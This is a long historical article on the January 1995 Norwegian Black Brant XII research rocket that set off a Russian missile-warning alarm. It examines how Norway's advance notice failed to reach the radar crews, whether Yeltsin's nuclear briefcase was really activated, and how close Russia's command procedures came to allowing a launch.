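# The Norwegian rocket incident of January 1995 and Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase

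## The launch, Norway's advance notice and the Russian alarm

The Norwegian rocket incident was a false alarm in Russia's missile warning system on 25 January 1995. Norwegian and American scientists had fired a research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. A Russian radar picked it up and the warning system apparently raised an alarm, although Norway had announced the launch five weeks earlier. The next day President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Many writers have since described the episode as one of the closest the world has come to nuclear war. Specialists on the Russian system dispute both that anyone activated the briefcase that day and that a launch was possible.

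A sounding rocket carries instruments to high altitude and falls back without entering orbit. Russia's early-warning system consists of the radars, satellites and command centres that detect missile launches and report them to the General Staff, the central command of the armed forces, which also transmits launch orders. Many accounts hold that the research rocket looked on radar like a Trident, an American submarine-launched nuclear missile. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a Cheget, the portable terminal known as the Russian "nuclear briefcase". Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles on the evidence of warning sensors alone, before any attacking warhead has exploded.

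### The rocket and its experiment

The rocket was a Black Brant XII, a four-stage, solid-fuel vehicle from the Canadian company Bristol Aerospace. It stood 21 metres tall and weighed about six tons, according to Higgins's February 1995 report in The Independent, *How Boris saved the Kremlin*. *Black Brant XII Launch Vehicle*, a NASA description of the type, lists a peak altitude of about 500 km with a payload of 1,150 pounds (520 kg) and about 1,500 km with 300 pounds (136 kg). The January flight came close to the higher altitude.

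The scientists needed that height for their experiment, NASA's *Sounding of the Cleft Ion Fountain Energization Region (SCIFER)*, which studied a stream of charged particles that rises thousands of miles into space from the sunlit side of the polar atmosphere. Researchers had discovered this "fountain" with a satellite instrument ten years earlier. It was unclear what gave the particles the energy to escape, and the team wanted to fly seven instruments through the region where they gain it. The density of charged particles dropped quickly as the payload climbed, then rose again near the top of the arc, where the payload entered the fountain. The physicist Roger Arnoldy of the University of New Hampshire, who ran some of the instruments, reported the first rocket data taken above 1,000 km in that part of the sky (Arnoldy, in *Cleft Ion Fountain Energization Region*).

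Nobody could name the launch day in advance because the launch depended on the right aurora appearing. The mission's lead scientist watched the sky from an observatory in Longyearbyen, on the Svalbard archipelago, while the rocket waited on Andøya. Deehr's *SCIFER-Ground-Based Observations* lists the launch conditions, which included green auroral arcs against a red background, pulsations in the Earth's magnetic field, and limits on the magnetic field arriving with the solar wind. The team could hold the countdown at two and a half minutes and resume it when all the conditions were met, so that the payload would reach its peak twelve minutes after lift-off with the aurora still in place.

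Conditions were right on the morning of 25 January, and the rocket launched at 06:24:48 UTC (07:24 in Norway, 09:24 in Moscow). It flew north over Svalbard, peaked at nearly 1,500 km, and came down after about 23 minutes. That agrees with the landing time a Russian air defence source gave later that day, 9:48 a.m., evidently Moscow time.

Andøya had launched some 600 research rockets before this one without any trouble from Moscow. But Norwegian Defence Ministry spokesman Stig Karlsen told the Los Angeles Times that this was the largest to date (*‘Missile Attack’ on Russia Was Just a Science Probe*, 1995). Its altitude would still be close to the range's record, which Andøya Space puts at about 1,600 km (*Sub-orbital and science services*).

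### The note of 21 December 1994

Norway's main official warning was a diplomatic note from its Foreign Ministry, dated 21 December 1994. Karlsen gave the press the date as 14 December, but the Norwegian embassy in Moscow also gave the 21st. A 1988 Soviet-American agreement on announcing ballistic missile launches did not cover scientific flights, as Chatham House, a London policy institute, notes in a 2022 study of nuclear close calls.

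The ministry addressed the note to the heads of all foreign missions in Oslo. It announced an "international scientific rocket campaign" between 15 January and 10 February, with launches of one four-stage Black Brant XII and two small weather rockets. Any of them could go up between 05:00 and 12:00 local time on any day of the period, which left a seven-hour window on each of 27 days for a 23-minute flight. The ministry also listed the areas where the spent stages would fall and advised "seagoing traffic" to be aware of them. It asked the missions to pass the information to their national authorities but added that no reply was necessary, so Norway had no acknowledgement to show whether anyone in Moscow had read the note.

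A careful reader could have worked out the distances from the coordinates. The launcher stood at 69°17′40″ N, and the predicted impact point of the fourth stage was 85°38′ N, a difference of 16°20′, or 980 minutes of latitude. One minute of latitude is one nautical mile, so the last stage would land about 980 nautical miles, or 1,800 km, to the north. The small difference in longitude adds about three miles. The same calculation for the other entries gives the following.

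| Falling part | Predicted impact point | Distance from the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Black Brant XII, first stage | a sector beside the launcher | under 1 nautical mile |
| Black Brant XII, second stage | 69°25′ N | 7 nautical miles (14 km) |
| Black Brant XII, third stage | 73°27′ N | 250 nautical miles (460 km) |
| Black Brant XII, fourth stage | 85°38′ N | 980 nautical miles (1,800 km) |
| Weather rocket, final impact | 70°10′ N | 52 nautical miles (97 km) |

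Anyone who did this arithmetic would have seen that one of the three rockets was to fly nearly twenty times as far as the other two, and would have concluded that it was large. But the ministry did not state its length, weight or peak altitude, and the altitude cannot be worked out from the impact point alone. A rocket that covers 1,800 km by the path that takes the least energy peaks at somewhat over 400 km. The Black Brant went more than three times as high because the scientists fired it steeply. So even an attentive reader in Moscow would have expected a long flight, but not the very high arc that the radar was about to detect.

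The press muddled the landing place. Higgins reported that the last part of the rocket fell into the sea off Spitsbergen, the main island of Svalbard, and the Los Angeles Times reported that it landed in the archipelago itself, 969 miles from the launch site. But a flight of 969 miles (1,560 km) due north from Andøya ends at about 83° N, well beyond Svalbard's northernmost islands, which lie near 81° N, so "near Spitsbergen" is at best a loose description. NASA says the payload passed over the heart of the archipelago and struck the polar ice cap, which agrees with the note.

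Besides the note, Norway issued a notice to airmen, the standard warning to pilots, over the international network that links air traffic control centres. On the day of the launch, the authorities announced the time and place on the radio frequencies that ships use and informed regional air traffic control. According to Higgins, a Russian scientist was among the visitors at the range that morning.

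### Why the radar crews did not expect it

On the day of the launch, a Russian government spokesman, Valery Grishin, confirmed that Norway had fully informed the Russian side, The Moscow Times reported in *False Report Of Missile Attack Sets Off Alarm*. His statement counts against two explanations of what happened to the notice. Chatham House traces the first, that the letter "got lost in the mail", to the American senator Pat Roberts. That version also fits poorly with a note that went to embassies in Oslo. *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018), from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, gives the second, that the message never reached Russian officials, probably because of a bureaucratic error.

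A more common explanation blames the Russian Foreign Ministry for failing to pass the note to the military. Five days after the launch, Yury Fokin, who headed the ministry's department for the region, denied this, saying that his colleagues had relayed the announcement to the Defence Ministry twice, on 28 and 30 December. The Moscow Times reported in *Ministry Warned, Twice* that the Defence Ministry would not comment. Fokin was defending his own office, and he had just become ambassador to Oslo, so he had reason to want the quarrel over. The paper mentions no document supporting his account. Still, he gave two exact dates, which the Defence Ministry could have contradicted but did not, and those who blame the Foreign Ministry have offered nothing as specific.

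In one version of the charge, an unnamed Russian general told the press that diplomats had taken the note's wording literally and, because it asked for a warning to seafarers, had warned sailors but not the military. The note does contain such a passage, but it also asks for "national authorities" to be informed, which no literal reader could take to mean only ships' captains. The story rests on one anonymous officer, whose own service was the other possible culprit, and it cannot be true if Fokin's account is.

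That leaves a failure inside the military. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), Pavel Podvig, an independent specialist on Russian nuclear forces, concludes that the notification most likely did not reach the radar's operators, and perhaps not the early-warning command centre either. This fits Fokin's dates, since the message could have arrived at the Defence Ministry at the end of December and gone no further. Podvig adds that the rocket's unusual size may have contributed. In an earlier comment, he suggested that someone might have registered the letter but nobody noticed how much bigger this rocket would be, so the crews expected another routine launch. This is quite believable, because the note's only clues to size were the words "four stage" and a set of coordinates, but there is no direct evidence for it. A 1999 Jamestown Foundation news item, *Norwegian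 Missile Launch a “Routine” Event This Time*, says the information was "somehow lost in the Russian bureaucracy". The public record does not allow much more precision, but a breakdown between the Defence Ministry and the radar fits the known statements best.

### The alarm and the Interfax report

A radar near Olenegorsk, on the Kola peninsula in Russia's far north-west, detected the rocket. Anatoly Sokolov, a general in the warning service, later recalled that the duty officer reported a ballistic missile rising from Norwegian territory. In remarks reproduced by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he explained that a civilian and a nuclear missile look practically the same in the first stage of flight. PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* noted ten years after the event that Russia had never officially disclosed what happened next. The public first heard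 of the incident more than six hours after the rocket landed on the ice.

At 4:15 p.m. Moscow time a Russian military source telephoned Interfax, a Moscow news agency, and said that a "combat missile" from a northern European country had violated Russian airspace and that Russian forces had intercepted it. Interfax knew the source as well placed and previously reliable, and published the story. Governments began making enquiries, and the dollar rose by about three quarters of a pfennig against the German mark, which traders considered vulnerable to bad news from Russia. The head of the Andøya range at first thought the calls were a practical joke. About 50 minutes after its first report, Interfax quoted a second source, in the air defence command, who said that the missile had come down outside Russian territory, as its observed path had indicated. The agency then withdrew the claim of an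 interception and blamed false information from a senior officer, but it continued to cite sources who insisted that the rocket was military.

No interception could have taken place. Podvig points out that Russia had no missile defences in the region, and Bruce Blair, a nuclear expert at the Brookings Institution in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that the claim was "totally preposterous". The experiment is further proof, because the scientists got the data they had come for. According to Deehr, the payload's signal was lost 19 minutes and 45 seconds after launch, only a few minutes before the end of the flight. It is not known why the source told Interfax otherwise. Blair guessed that the story might have been a scare tactic, a product of garbled rumours about the radar report, or the work of a crank.

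News of the incident appeared the same day, and the Los Angeles Times story ran on 26 January, although some popular accounts say it took a week. Yeltsin made his remark about the briefcase that Thursday, while visiting the provincial city of Lipetsk. *Yeltsin Used Hot Line to Track Path Of Missile* (The Moscow Times) and *Yeltsin goes to the provinces for reassurance* (Higgins, 1995) both reported it at once. The public got no warning during the flight.

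It remains in dispute whether Yeltsin or anyone else activated a briefcase on 25 January, and whether the alarm, however far it travelled, could have led to a nuclear launch. EUCOM, the American military command for Europe, asserts in its history of the day that Russia almost launched a nuclear attack. Podvig told Russia Matters, for *This Week in History* (2020), that the alarm was highly unlikely to have reached Yeltsin, and that he could see no way for it to have ended in a launch.

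## Whether Yeltsin's briefcase was activated that day

An alarm from Olenegorsk had to pass through a series of command centres to reach Yeltsin, and officers at each one could probably have stopped it. No official record shows how far this alarm got, so the claim that the briefcase was activated depends on what a few people said afterwards and on how well their accounts fit what outsiders know of the system.

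### From the radar to the president

Each radar reported to the command centre of the early-warning army, which ran the radars and satellites. Officers there added their assessment and forwarded the alarm to the main command centre of the Air Defence Forces, which informed the command centre of the General Staff. Podvig reconstructs this route from Soviet practice and thinks the basic procedures have probably not changed since.

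An alarm came with a label for its scale, such as "a single target" or "a massive launch". Podvig thinks that an alarm for a massive launch may have gone straight to the top, with assessments to follow, while the lower centres may have had to confirm a smaller alarm before passing it on. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of a 2001 handbook that Podvig edited, describes a similar rule, in which an alarm might skip confirmation only if the signs of an attack exceeded a certain minimum. A warning based on radar alone could also require stricter criteria and longer tracking than one that began with the satellites. The Black Brant was a single rocket, and Chatham House notes that Russia's satellites were watching the missile fields of the continental United States. If these descriptions are right, the alarm was the kind that moved slowest and depended most on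 the judgement of duty officers. The descriptions are tentative, though. According to the handbook's notes, which rely on an earlier book by Blair, there is almost no public information about the system.

Terminals called Krokus showed senior officers the scale of a possible attack and its projected impact area. Once the General Staff had validated an alarm, its duty officer would call the political and military leaders over Kavkaz, the secure communication network that links the briefcase holders. Podvig believes all three holders had to be on this conference call.

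Even good evidence that the 1995 alarm reached Moscow would not show that it reached Yeltsin, because many alarms reached the General Staff but went no further. In January 1978 the commander of a radar unit in the Soviet Far East ran a training simulation of a Chinese missile attack without telling his superiors. The false alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's, and the early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the projected impact. According to Podvig, the alarm did not set off the procedure for a retaliatory launch.

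### What a briefcase displays and does

Bruce Blair described the Cheget in an interview for the American television series *Frontline*. He said it has a panel that displays information from the early-warning system, and that during an alert the president can hear the military's assessment over the telephone. The president can also use the Cheget to give the military permission to launch, but it has no button that fires a missile. The permission goes to officers at the General Staff, who authenticate it and send the launch orders themselves. In Podvig's slightly different account, the holders first use their terminals to send a preliminary command, an authorisation that makes it technically possible to send a launch order.

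The president does not look after the briefcase himself. Nine General Staff officers accompanied the Soviet president Mikhail Gorbachev on holiday in August 1991, according to a book by the prosecutors of the men who tried to overthrow him that month, parts of which are translated in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004). They worked in 24-hour watches of two operators and a signals officer, in a guest house about a hundred metres from his own. If Yeltsin had a similar team, at least three officers near him would have known of an alert on 25 January, as would the officers with the other two briefcases and the duty staff in Moscow.

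"Activated" can mean an alert signal on the briefcase, a conference between the holders, or a command sent from it. The claims about 25 January concern the signal and the conference. Podvig points out that nobody has suggested the leaders issued the preliminary command.

### Those who say it happened

Yeltsin is the only person on record who claims to have used a briefcase that day. He told journalists in Lipetsk on 26 January that he had "used for the first time my 'black' suitcase" the day before. He said he had instantly contacted the defence minister and the generals he needed, and that "we tracked the path of this rocket from beginning to end". *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), published by the Harvard-based site Russia Matters, reproduces this wording from the Financial Times.

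This is a first-hand statement, made within about a day and specific about whom he called, so it would be odd to dismiss it only because he was a politician. But Yeltsin was unreliable on the points that outsiders could check, and parts of his statement cannot be right. The rocket was in the air for 23 minutes, and the alarm took some of those minutes to pass up through the command centres, so he could not have followed the flight live from the start. He also boasted that "not a minute passed" before Russia knew where the rocket had come from and where it would land. Higgins found the official version "full of holes" because Yeltsin and the military described a small, stealthy rocket that was unusually hard to detect, but it was large and loaded with transmitters.

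Mikhail Kolesnikov, the chief of the General Staff, made what Higgins called "an almost identical boast". His word ought to carry weight because he held one of the other two briefcases, but he also had every reason to back up the president's story. In the remarks that Higgins quotes, he spoke only of tracking the rocket and did not confirm that a briefcase had been activated. He said that three separate stations had followed the rocket, and he hoped that foreign observers who had written off Russia's forces after seeing them in Chechnya would take note. Olenegorsk was not necessarily the only radar involved, since the army newspaper Krasnaya Zvezda later credited the station at Pechora too.

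The most detailed account is David Hoffman's article in The Washington Post of 15 March 1998, which Senator Roberts's *NATO Expansion* (1998) reprinted in the Congressional Record two days later. Hoffman's main source for the chain of events was Nikolai Devyanin, the chief designer of the briefcase. According to Devyanin, the radar operators feared a reprimand for a false alarm. But they also remembered Mathias Rust, the young German who had flown a light aircraft through Soviet air defences in 1987 and landed on Red Square, and the missile could have hit the submarine bases on the Kola peninsula within five or six minutes. They reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. A duty general received the report on his Krokus terminal and also passed it on rather than risk being blamed for a disaster. The report then entered Kavkaz and set off an alert on all three briefcases,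 those of Yeltsin, Kolesnikov and Pavel Grachev, the defence minister. Yeltsin telephoned the other two, and they watched the flight on their terminals.

This is plausible, and Devyanin knew the equipment better than almost anyone. But Hoffman does not say that Devyanin was on duty that morning, or who told him what the radar operators and the general were thinking. The technical detail in his account does not show that an alert took place, because a designer could describe how one would travel either way. He also had a stake in the matter, since a real emergency in which the device had worked would have been a good argument for it. Tsypkin cites Devyanin's article "The 'Nuclear Suitcase' Was Unavoidable", published in Moscow News in the week of 3 to 9 February 1995, days after Yeltsin's announcement.

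Nikolai Sokov wrote a memo on the incident in October 1997, five months before Hoffman's article, so he was not repeating Hoffman. He wrote that the computers classified the rocket as a combat missile and that the system "was automatically activated up to the top", including the briefcase, before the alert ended within minutes. Sokov worked at the Soviet and then the Russian Foreign Ministry from 1987 to 1992, which gave him inside knowledge of the politics of nuclear weapons, but he left three years before the launch and could not have witnessed the alarm. His word "automatically" is also hard to reconcile with descriptions of the system, in which only large attacks trigger automatic transmission. Sokov may have known of an exception, or he may have inferred the alert from what Yeltsin had said.

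Blair gave Frontline a similar story, apparently in 1998 or early 1999, since he placed a January 1997 strike "a year or two ago". In his version, the radar operators passed the problem to the early-warning centre outside Moscow and to the General Staff's wartime command post at Chekhov. Neither could identify the rocket, and the General Staff activated the briefcases and began an emergency conference. Blair was a former American missile launch officer who had spent years studying Soviet and Russian command systems, and he had good contacts among the people who ran them. But he was in Washington that day, and he introduced his account of the radar picture with "I believe, though I don't know for sure" and the next step with "what I believe they did". He described the activation of the briefcases without such qualifications, though he offered no new source for it. He was also campaigning against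 keeping missiles ready for quick launch, and a real activation would have supported his argument.

Later accounts make the evidence look broader than it is. *Strategic Command and Control*, a reference page from the Federation of American Scientists, repeats Hoffman's sequence from the Krokus terminal to the three briefcases almost word for word and lists the Senate reprint among its sources. A 2007 historical dictionary calls the incident the only known time that any nuclear state has activated such a briefcase. Neither work adds a witness. The dozens of retellings seem to go back to Yeltsin, Devyanin, Blair and perhaps Sokov, and only Yeltsin would have been in the room.

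### The doubts and the alleged demonstration

Scepticism began at once. On 27 January Veronika Kutsilo wrote in Kommersant, a Moscow daily, that the rocket had come in "quite handy" for a government in need of a propaganda success, and that Yeltsin might have mentioned the briefcase deliberately to sober the West. In the passages that Russia Matters translates, she questions why he said it but does not quite deny that it was true. Within nine days of the launch, some Western military observers in Moscow were telling Higgins that Yeltsin might have made up the story. They knew the Russian army well and had no obvious reason to protect Yeltsin, but Higgins does not name them or report any evidence, so their suggestion can only be treated as an opinion about him.

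Officers of the warning service also played the alarm down. Viktor Litovkin of the newspaper Izvestia reported in August 1997 that those at the station had been "quick to sort it out". One of them said the rocket was heading for Spitsbergen and required "no extraordinary actions on our part". If these officers were on duty that morning, they were much closer to the event than Devyanin or Blair, but they were also defending their own competence. Their commander, Sokolov, however, called the incident "an unscheduled training exercise" and said that "we all found ourselves under stress", which suggests that the alarm reached at least his own headquarters.

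The most systematic attempt to question people with knowledge of the event seems to have been an oral history workshop that Benoît Pelopidas, then a lecturer in international relations at the University of Bristol, wrote up in 2015. He presented new findings that August at a seminar in Monterey, California, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies announced as *The Closest We Ever Came to Nuclear War* (2015). Podvig relies on the workshop report to conclude that information about the launch reached some command centre in Moscow, and that no disinterested, knowledgeable source confirmed that anyone activated the terminals on 25 January.

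How much this silence proves depends on who was asked, and Podvig does not name the participants. His word "disinterested" also excludes Yeltsin and arguably Devyanin. Secrecy might explain some of the silence. Robert Bykov, a retired colonel who wrote about faults in the command system in 1997, told Hoffman that the security service had investigated him for it. Yet Russian veterans and historians have described worse failures in print, including the simulated Chinese attack of 1978 and a malfunction in the 1970s that mistakenly sent an alert order to about thirty command centres of the missile forces. Given these disclosures, it is significant that no one from the teams around the three briefcases appears in any of these accounts.

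In his memo for PONARS Eurasia ten years after the launch, Podvig wrote that the alarm "seems" to have gone all the way up the chain of command before the military recognised the rocket as harmless. By 2020 he thought that it had probably stopped at the command centre of the early-warning army. Two of the sources he now cites, the workshop report and a message that Blair sent him on 2 January 2014, date from between those statements.

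Podvig bases the suggestion that someone demonstrated the Cheget to Yeltsin the day after the launch on Blair's message. Chatham House mentions a version in which the purpose was to show off the readiness of the armed forces. Podvig does not quote the message, so it is unclear whether Blair had changed his mind about the activation or was only passing on what he had heard, and from whom. The message is second-hand evidence at best, but it is harder to attribute to bias because it weakened the story of a real activation, which Blair had done as much as anyone to spread.

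A demonstration would explain the strangest part of Yeltsin's statement, because a replay could show him the whole flight "from beginning to end". The dates fit less well, because Yeltsin said on 26 January, during his day trip to Lipetsk, that he had used the briefcase "yesterday". If the demonstration took place on the 26th, it must have happened before he spoke, either in Moscow that morning or on the journey, and he must have dated it a day too early, on purpose or by a slip of the tongue. Alternatively, Blair's informant may have had the date wrong. There may also have been an alert on the 25th and a demonstration afterwards to explain to the president what he had seen.

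It seems more likely that Yeltsin's briefcase was not activated on 25 January. A radar report of a single rocket was unlikely to be passed quickly to the president, and the one man who claims to have received the alert got other facts wrong. Testimony from one officer on Yeltsin's briefcase team could overturn this conclusion.

### Reasons to exaggerate

Contemporaries most often mentioned the war in Chechnya as the motive. The visit to Lipetsk was Yeltsin's first trip out of Moscow since he had sent troops to Chechnya, and his spokesman, Vyacheslav Kostikov, admitted to Higgins that it was meant to get away from the clamour about the war. According to Hoffman, many Russians took the remark about the briefcase as bravado with the same purpose.

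The army's reputation was at stake too. Yeltsin complained in Lipetsk that the media kept repeating "weak army, weak army", and cited the tracking of the rocket as proof that the army was not weak. Dan Plesch, of the British-American Security Information Council in Washington, compared this to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's use of bluster to hide Moscow's military inferiority in the 1960s. Tsypkin recalls that Yeltsin's staff used the briefcase for effect again in 1996, when they publicly made much of his taking it back from the prime minister as soon as he woke from heart surgery.

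Litovkin's sources in Izvestia described a quarrel inside the armed forces at the time of the launch over a proposal to put the warning and missile defence troops under the commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, who ran the land-based nuclear missiles. The incident gave those troops a chance to show Yeltsin how much he needed them and to delay the change. The missile forces eventually took over parts of the warning system between 1997 and 1999, though the arrangement did not last.

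Chechnya gave Yeltsin a reason to invent or exaggerate an alert in front of journalists, while the quarrel over command gave officers a reason to impress Yeltsin, who might then have repeated their embellished account in good faith. The second explanation fits a staged demonstration better, but it too depends on unnamed sources from two and a half years after the event. Motive alone cannot settle whether the briefcase was activated, because Yeltsin would have had just as much reason to boast if he really had used it that morning.

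## Whether the alarm could have led to a nuclear launch

Even if the alarm reached Yeltsin, Russia still had to take several steps before it could fire a missile. Experts disagree about which of those steps the command system actually required and how likely frightened people were to take them.

### How close the experts think it came

Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called 25 January 1995 "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". In his 1999 book *War Scare*, quoted by Russia Matters, he argued that no leader of a nuclear power had before opened a nuclear briefcase in earnest, facing an apparently real threat, with an immediate launch possible. His ranking therefore depends on whether the briefcase was activated, which is doubtful. It also treats a few minutes in 1995 as more dangerous than any moment of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and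 the Soviet Union were close to war.

Joseph Cirincione, who headed the Ploughshares Fund, an American foundation that works against nuclear weapons, went further. In *Nuclear Nightmares* (2013) he wrote that a global nuclear war "almost started by mistake" and added: "We believe his senior military officials advised him that he had to launch." His claim about the advice has no visible support. The passage does not identify the officials or explain who "we" are. Yeltsin mentioned no such advice in Lipetsk, though a story in which he overruled his generals would have suited him better than the one he told. Kolesnikov, who would have been one of the advisers, spoke only of tracking the rocket. Blair described the emergency conference to Frontline without mentioning a recommendation to launch. The nearest parallel is a 2018 article in the Moscow newspaper Nezavisimaya Gazeta, according to which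 Yeltsin was given the option of retaliation and "did not hurry". That article describes an option rather than advice, and it appeared 23 years after the event. Cirincione also wrote that Yeltsin concluded that his radars were in error, when they were correctly tracking a real rocket.

Blair himself was more careful, saying that there was "definitely a risk" of a mistaken launch but that its size was hard to judge. He thought the calm political context had made the incident less dangerous, and that a domestic or international crisis would have made it far worse. Russia already had a domestic crisis, the war in Chechnya, so the calm can only have been in its relations with the West.

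Vladimir Dvorkin, a general who directed one of the Defence Ministry's main research institutes, saw no danger "at all". In Hoffman's article he says that even an irrational leader would not launch because of one missile. When Russia Matters asked Podvig to rank the incident against other near misses, he gave it "probably" 3 out of 10 and said that there had been far more serious ones during the Cold War.

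Alexander Pikayev, an arms control expert who surveyed the warning system in 1997, said in Frontline's interview *alexander pikayev* that the system had "demonstrated its efficiency". The Russian military also considered the outcome a success, according to PONARS Eurasia, because the alarm had stopped at the right time. This argument is weak because one good outcome does not show how large the safety margin was, and a system that worked perfectly would not have raised an alarm about a rocket that Norway had announced.

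### The attack that the rocket resembled

A Trident fired from the Norwegian Sea could threaten Russia in two ways. It could scatter eight nuclear bombs over Moscow within 15 minutes, as *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997) described. Or it could explode high above the Arctic and blind the Russian radars just before the main attack. Such an explosion also produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can disable radars and electronics. Western officials told Hoffman that fear of a pulse might have been one reason the duty general passed the alarm on. The army newspaper Krasnaya Zvezda described much the same scenario in 2014. A rocket flying away from Russia could not hit Moscow, but it might still blind the radars.

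The rocket resembled a Trident in its flight as well as its size. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, compared its flight with those of two Trident models. The Black Brant dropped its first and second stages too low for the radar to see. The third stage also burned out below the radar's horizon, but momentum carried it up into view, where it trailed the rest of the rocket at about the same speed and distance as a Trident's discarded first stage trails the missile. The fourth stage then climbed at about the same speed and height as a Trident burning its second stage, and the rocket shed its nosecone about where a Trident does. Blair and his co-authors add that the separating stages made the rocket look as if it might be several missiles.

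The rocket's path was also consistent with an American attack. NASA's tracking showed that it crossed the route land-based missiles would take to Moscow from American missile fields, which Common Dreams' *How a Nuclear Near-Miss in '95 Would Be a Disaster Today* (2015) places at Grand Forks, North Dakota. An explosion on that route could have made it impossible to determine from Russia's radars how many missiles were coming.

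Forden and colleagues thought it "a near certainty" that Russia had programmed its radar computers to raise an alarm at this pattern. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995* describes the match with a Trident as a fact. Russia has never disclosed what its computers reported, so the match is an inference from the physics. The inference is a good one, and it explains why a competent crew might have sounded the alarm over a rocket heading north.

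### The ten-minute deadline

Blair said that Russian command posts had ten minutes to detect an attack, assess it and decide whether to retaliate, and that confusion may have taken up as many as eight of them. Later in the same interview, he gave about ten minutes for assessment, decision and the transmission of orders, which would leave less time for the decision. His 1997 article allowed under 15 minutes for everything from detection to sending the launch order. Hoffman gave the president about eight minutes to decide. These figures roughly agree if they cover different intervals, but they are too imprecise to show that Yeltsin had exactly two minutes left.

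The deadline for a decision is the last moment at which Russia could fire before the attacking warheads land. If the leaders have not decided by then, they lose that option, but no missile is launched. Eight minutes of confusion therefore did not by themselves bring Russia closer to a launch, but the danger was that the leaders would feel forced to guess whether the attack was real.

Radar tracking could in principle have settled the matter sooner. The rocket's last motor burned out 93 seconds after launch, according to Hoffman, and a short period of tracking after that could have shown where the coasting rocket would land. Sokolov, the warning service general, said that on an optimal trajectory it could have flown 3,500 km, which he gave as the distance to Moscow. (Moscow is actually about 1,850 km from Andøya.) But the rocket's possible range on another course no longer mattered once the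 motor had stopped. Operators who took it for a Trident on its second stage could not be sure where it would land, because a Trident has a third stage that could still change its path. That doubt should have passed within a couple of minutes, when no further burn appeared.

Published accounts differ on how long the alert lasted. Blair and colleagues write that senior officers needed about eight minutes to determine that the rocket was heading far out to sea. Forden and his co-authors mention reports that the Russians tracked it for roughly ten minutes, until it was near its peak, before they ended the alert. The rocket peaked about twelve minutes after lift-off, so the ten-minute figure fits if the radar picked it up in the second or third minute. A 2020 article in the newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta put the crisis at around half an hour, which is longer than the flight.

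If the course was clear early on, the officers may have kept watching because they feared a blinding explosion, which a northward course did not rule out. Forden and his co-authors suggest that the officers had too little information about other Tridents. In January 1995 Russia had a full set of nine Oko satellites, which took turns rising high over northern Europe, where they could see all the missile fields in the continental United States. They would have detected a launch from those fields within minutes, long before the missiles came into radar range, so the leaders could know that no land-based attack was under way. But the leaders had no reliable way to rule out an attack by submarines in the Atlantic or the Pacific, and missiles from the Pacific could have destroyed Moscow without warning.

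The satellites could thus reassure the leaders about only part of the American arsenal, but their evidence counted heavily against the blinding scenario. An attacker blinds radars to hide the missiles that follow, and the land-based missiles that would have flown this route were still in their silos.

### From the alarm to a launch order

Podvig has reconstructed what would have had to happen next, mainly from what is known of Soviet procedure:

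1. The General Staff receives the alarm and validates it.
2. Its duty officer sets up the Kavkaz conference call between the three briefcase holders.
3. If they agree on it, they send the preliminary command. Until then, the forces are physically unable to carry out a launch order in peacetime.
4. The General Staff waits for confirmation of the attack, normally in the form of nuclear explosions on Russian soil.
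5. The leaders decide whether to issue the launch order. They can still refuse, and Podvig thinks that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated for a single missile or even a single explosion.

On this account, even in the most dramatic version of the morning, the leaders got no further than the conference call. The worst they could have done next was send the preliminary command. That would have been serious, because the command also authorises a reserve command post to order a launch by itself. But the post can do so only after detecting nuclear explosions and losing contact with the leadership, and there were no nuclear explosions on 25 January.

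Yeltsin could not have sent the permission alone either. According to *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin 2019), the permission takes effect only when the code arrives from at least two of the three briefcases. This rules out Cirincione's picture of a president deciding whether to "push the button". However, Blair believed that the General Staff had the codes to launch without any of the briefcase holders, so they may not have been the last safeguard. No one has suggested that the General Staff considered doing so in 1995.

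The wait for explosions is the most important and most disputed step in Podvig's argument. He did not always describe the system this way. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the chapter in his 2001 handbook, called launch on warning the main Soviet option and said explosions were required only for a launch without the leadership. In 2005, a summary of his PONARS Eurasia memo still named the Soviet Union as one of two states that had implemented launch on warning.

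He explained his later view in a 2019 post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project that reproduced notes Gennady Khromov had written on a copy of the handbook's Russian edition. Khromov, who had worked since the 1960s with the commission that oversaw the Soviet arms industry, wrote that the launch order could come "only after first nuclear explosions on the territory" of the country under attack. He also wrote that the Russian term *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*, which writers often use for launch on warning, meant a strike launched after some warheads had landed and while others were still on their way. Part of the dispute may therefore come from a mistranslation. Read literally, Khromov's rule would have forbidden a launch even if a real Trident had exploded over the Arctic, because the explosion would not have been on Russian soil.

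Khromov was well placed to know. Podvig could recall nothing in the surviving Soviet documents he had seen that contradicted Khromov's account, and his 2025 paper also cites a book by Valery Yarynich, a former officer who had worked on the command system. But waiting for explosions seems to have been a policy rather than a technical constraint, since Podvig writes in his paper that the system technically allowed a launch order based on warning alone. The preliminary command was harder to bypass. When a reader asked whether an impatient leader could skip it, Podvig replied that there was no shortcut.

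### Whether Russia still followed Soviet practice

Blair's strongest argument is that the Soviet rules had been made for different forces. The Soviet Union could wait because it could hide submarines in the oceans and mobile missiles in the forests. By the mid-1990s Russia could not pay for this. In 1997, according to Blair and his co-authors, it usually had only two of its 26 missile submarines on patrol. It could disperse only one or two regiments of truck-mounted missiles, while about 40 more regiments of nine missiles each stayed in garages, where they were easier to destroy than missiles in silos. They wrote that the General Staff "evidently" feared that only tens of missiles would survive an American attack, and that Russia therefore kept some docked submarines and garaged mobile missiles ready to launch on warning, as it did its silo missiles. Blair told Frontline that Russia relied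 on quick launch more than ever before.

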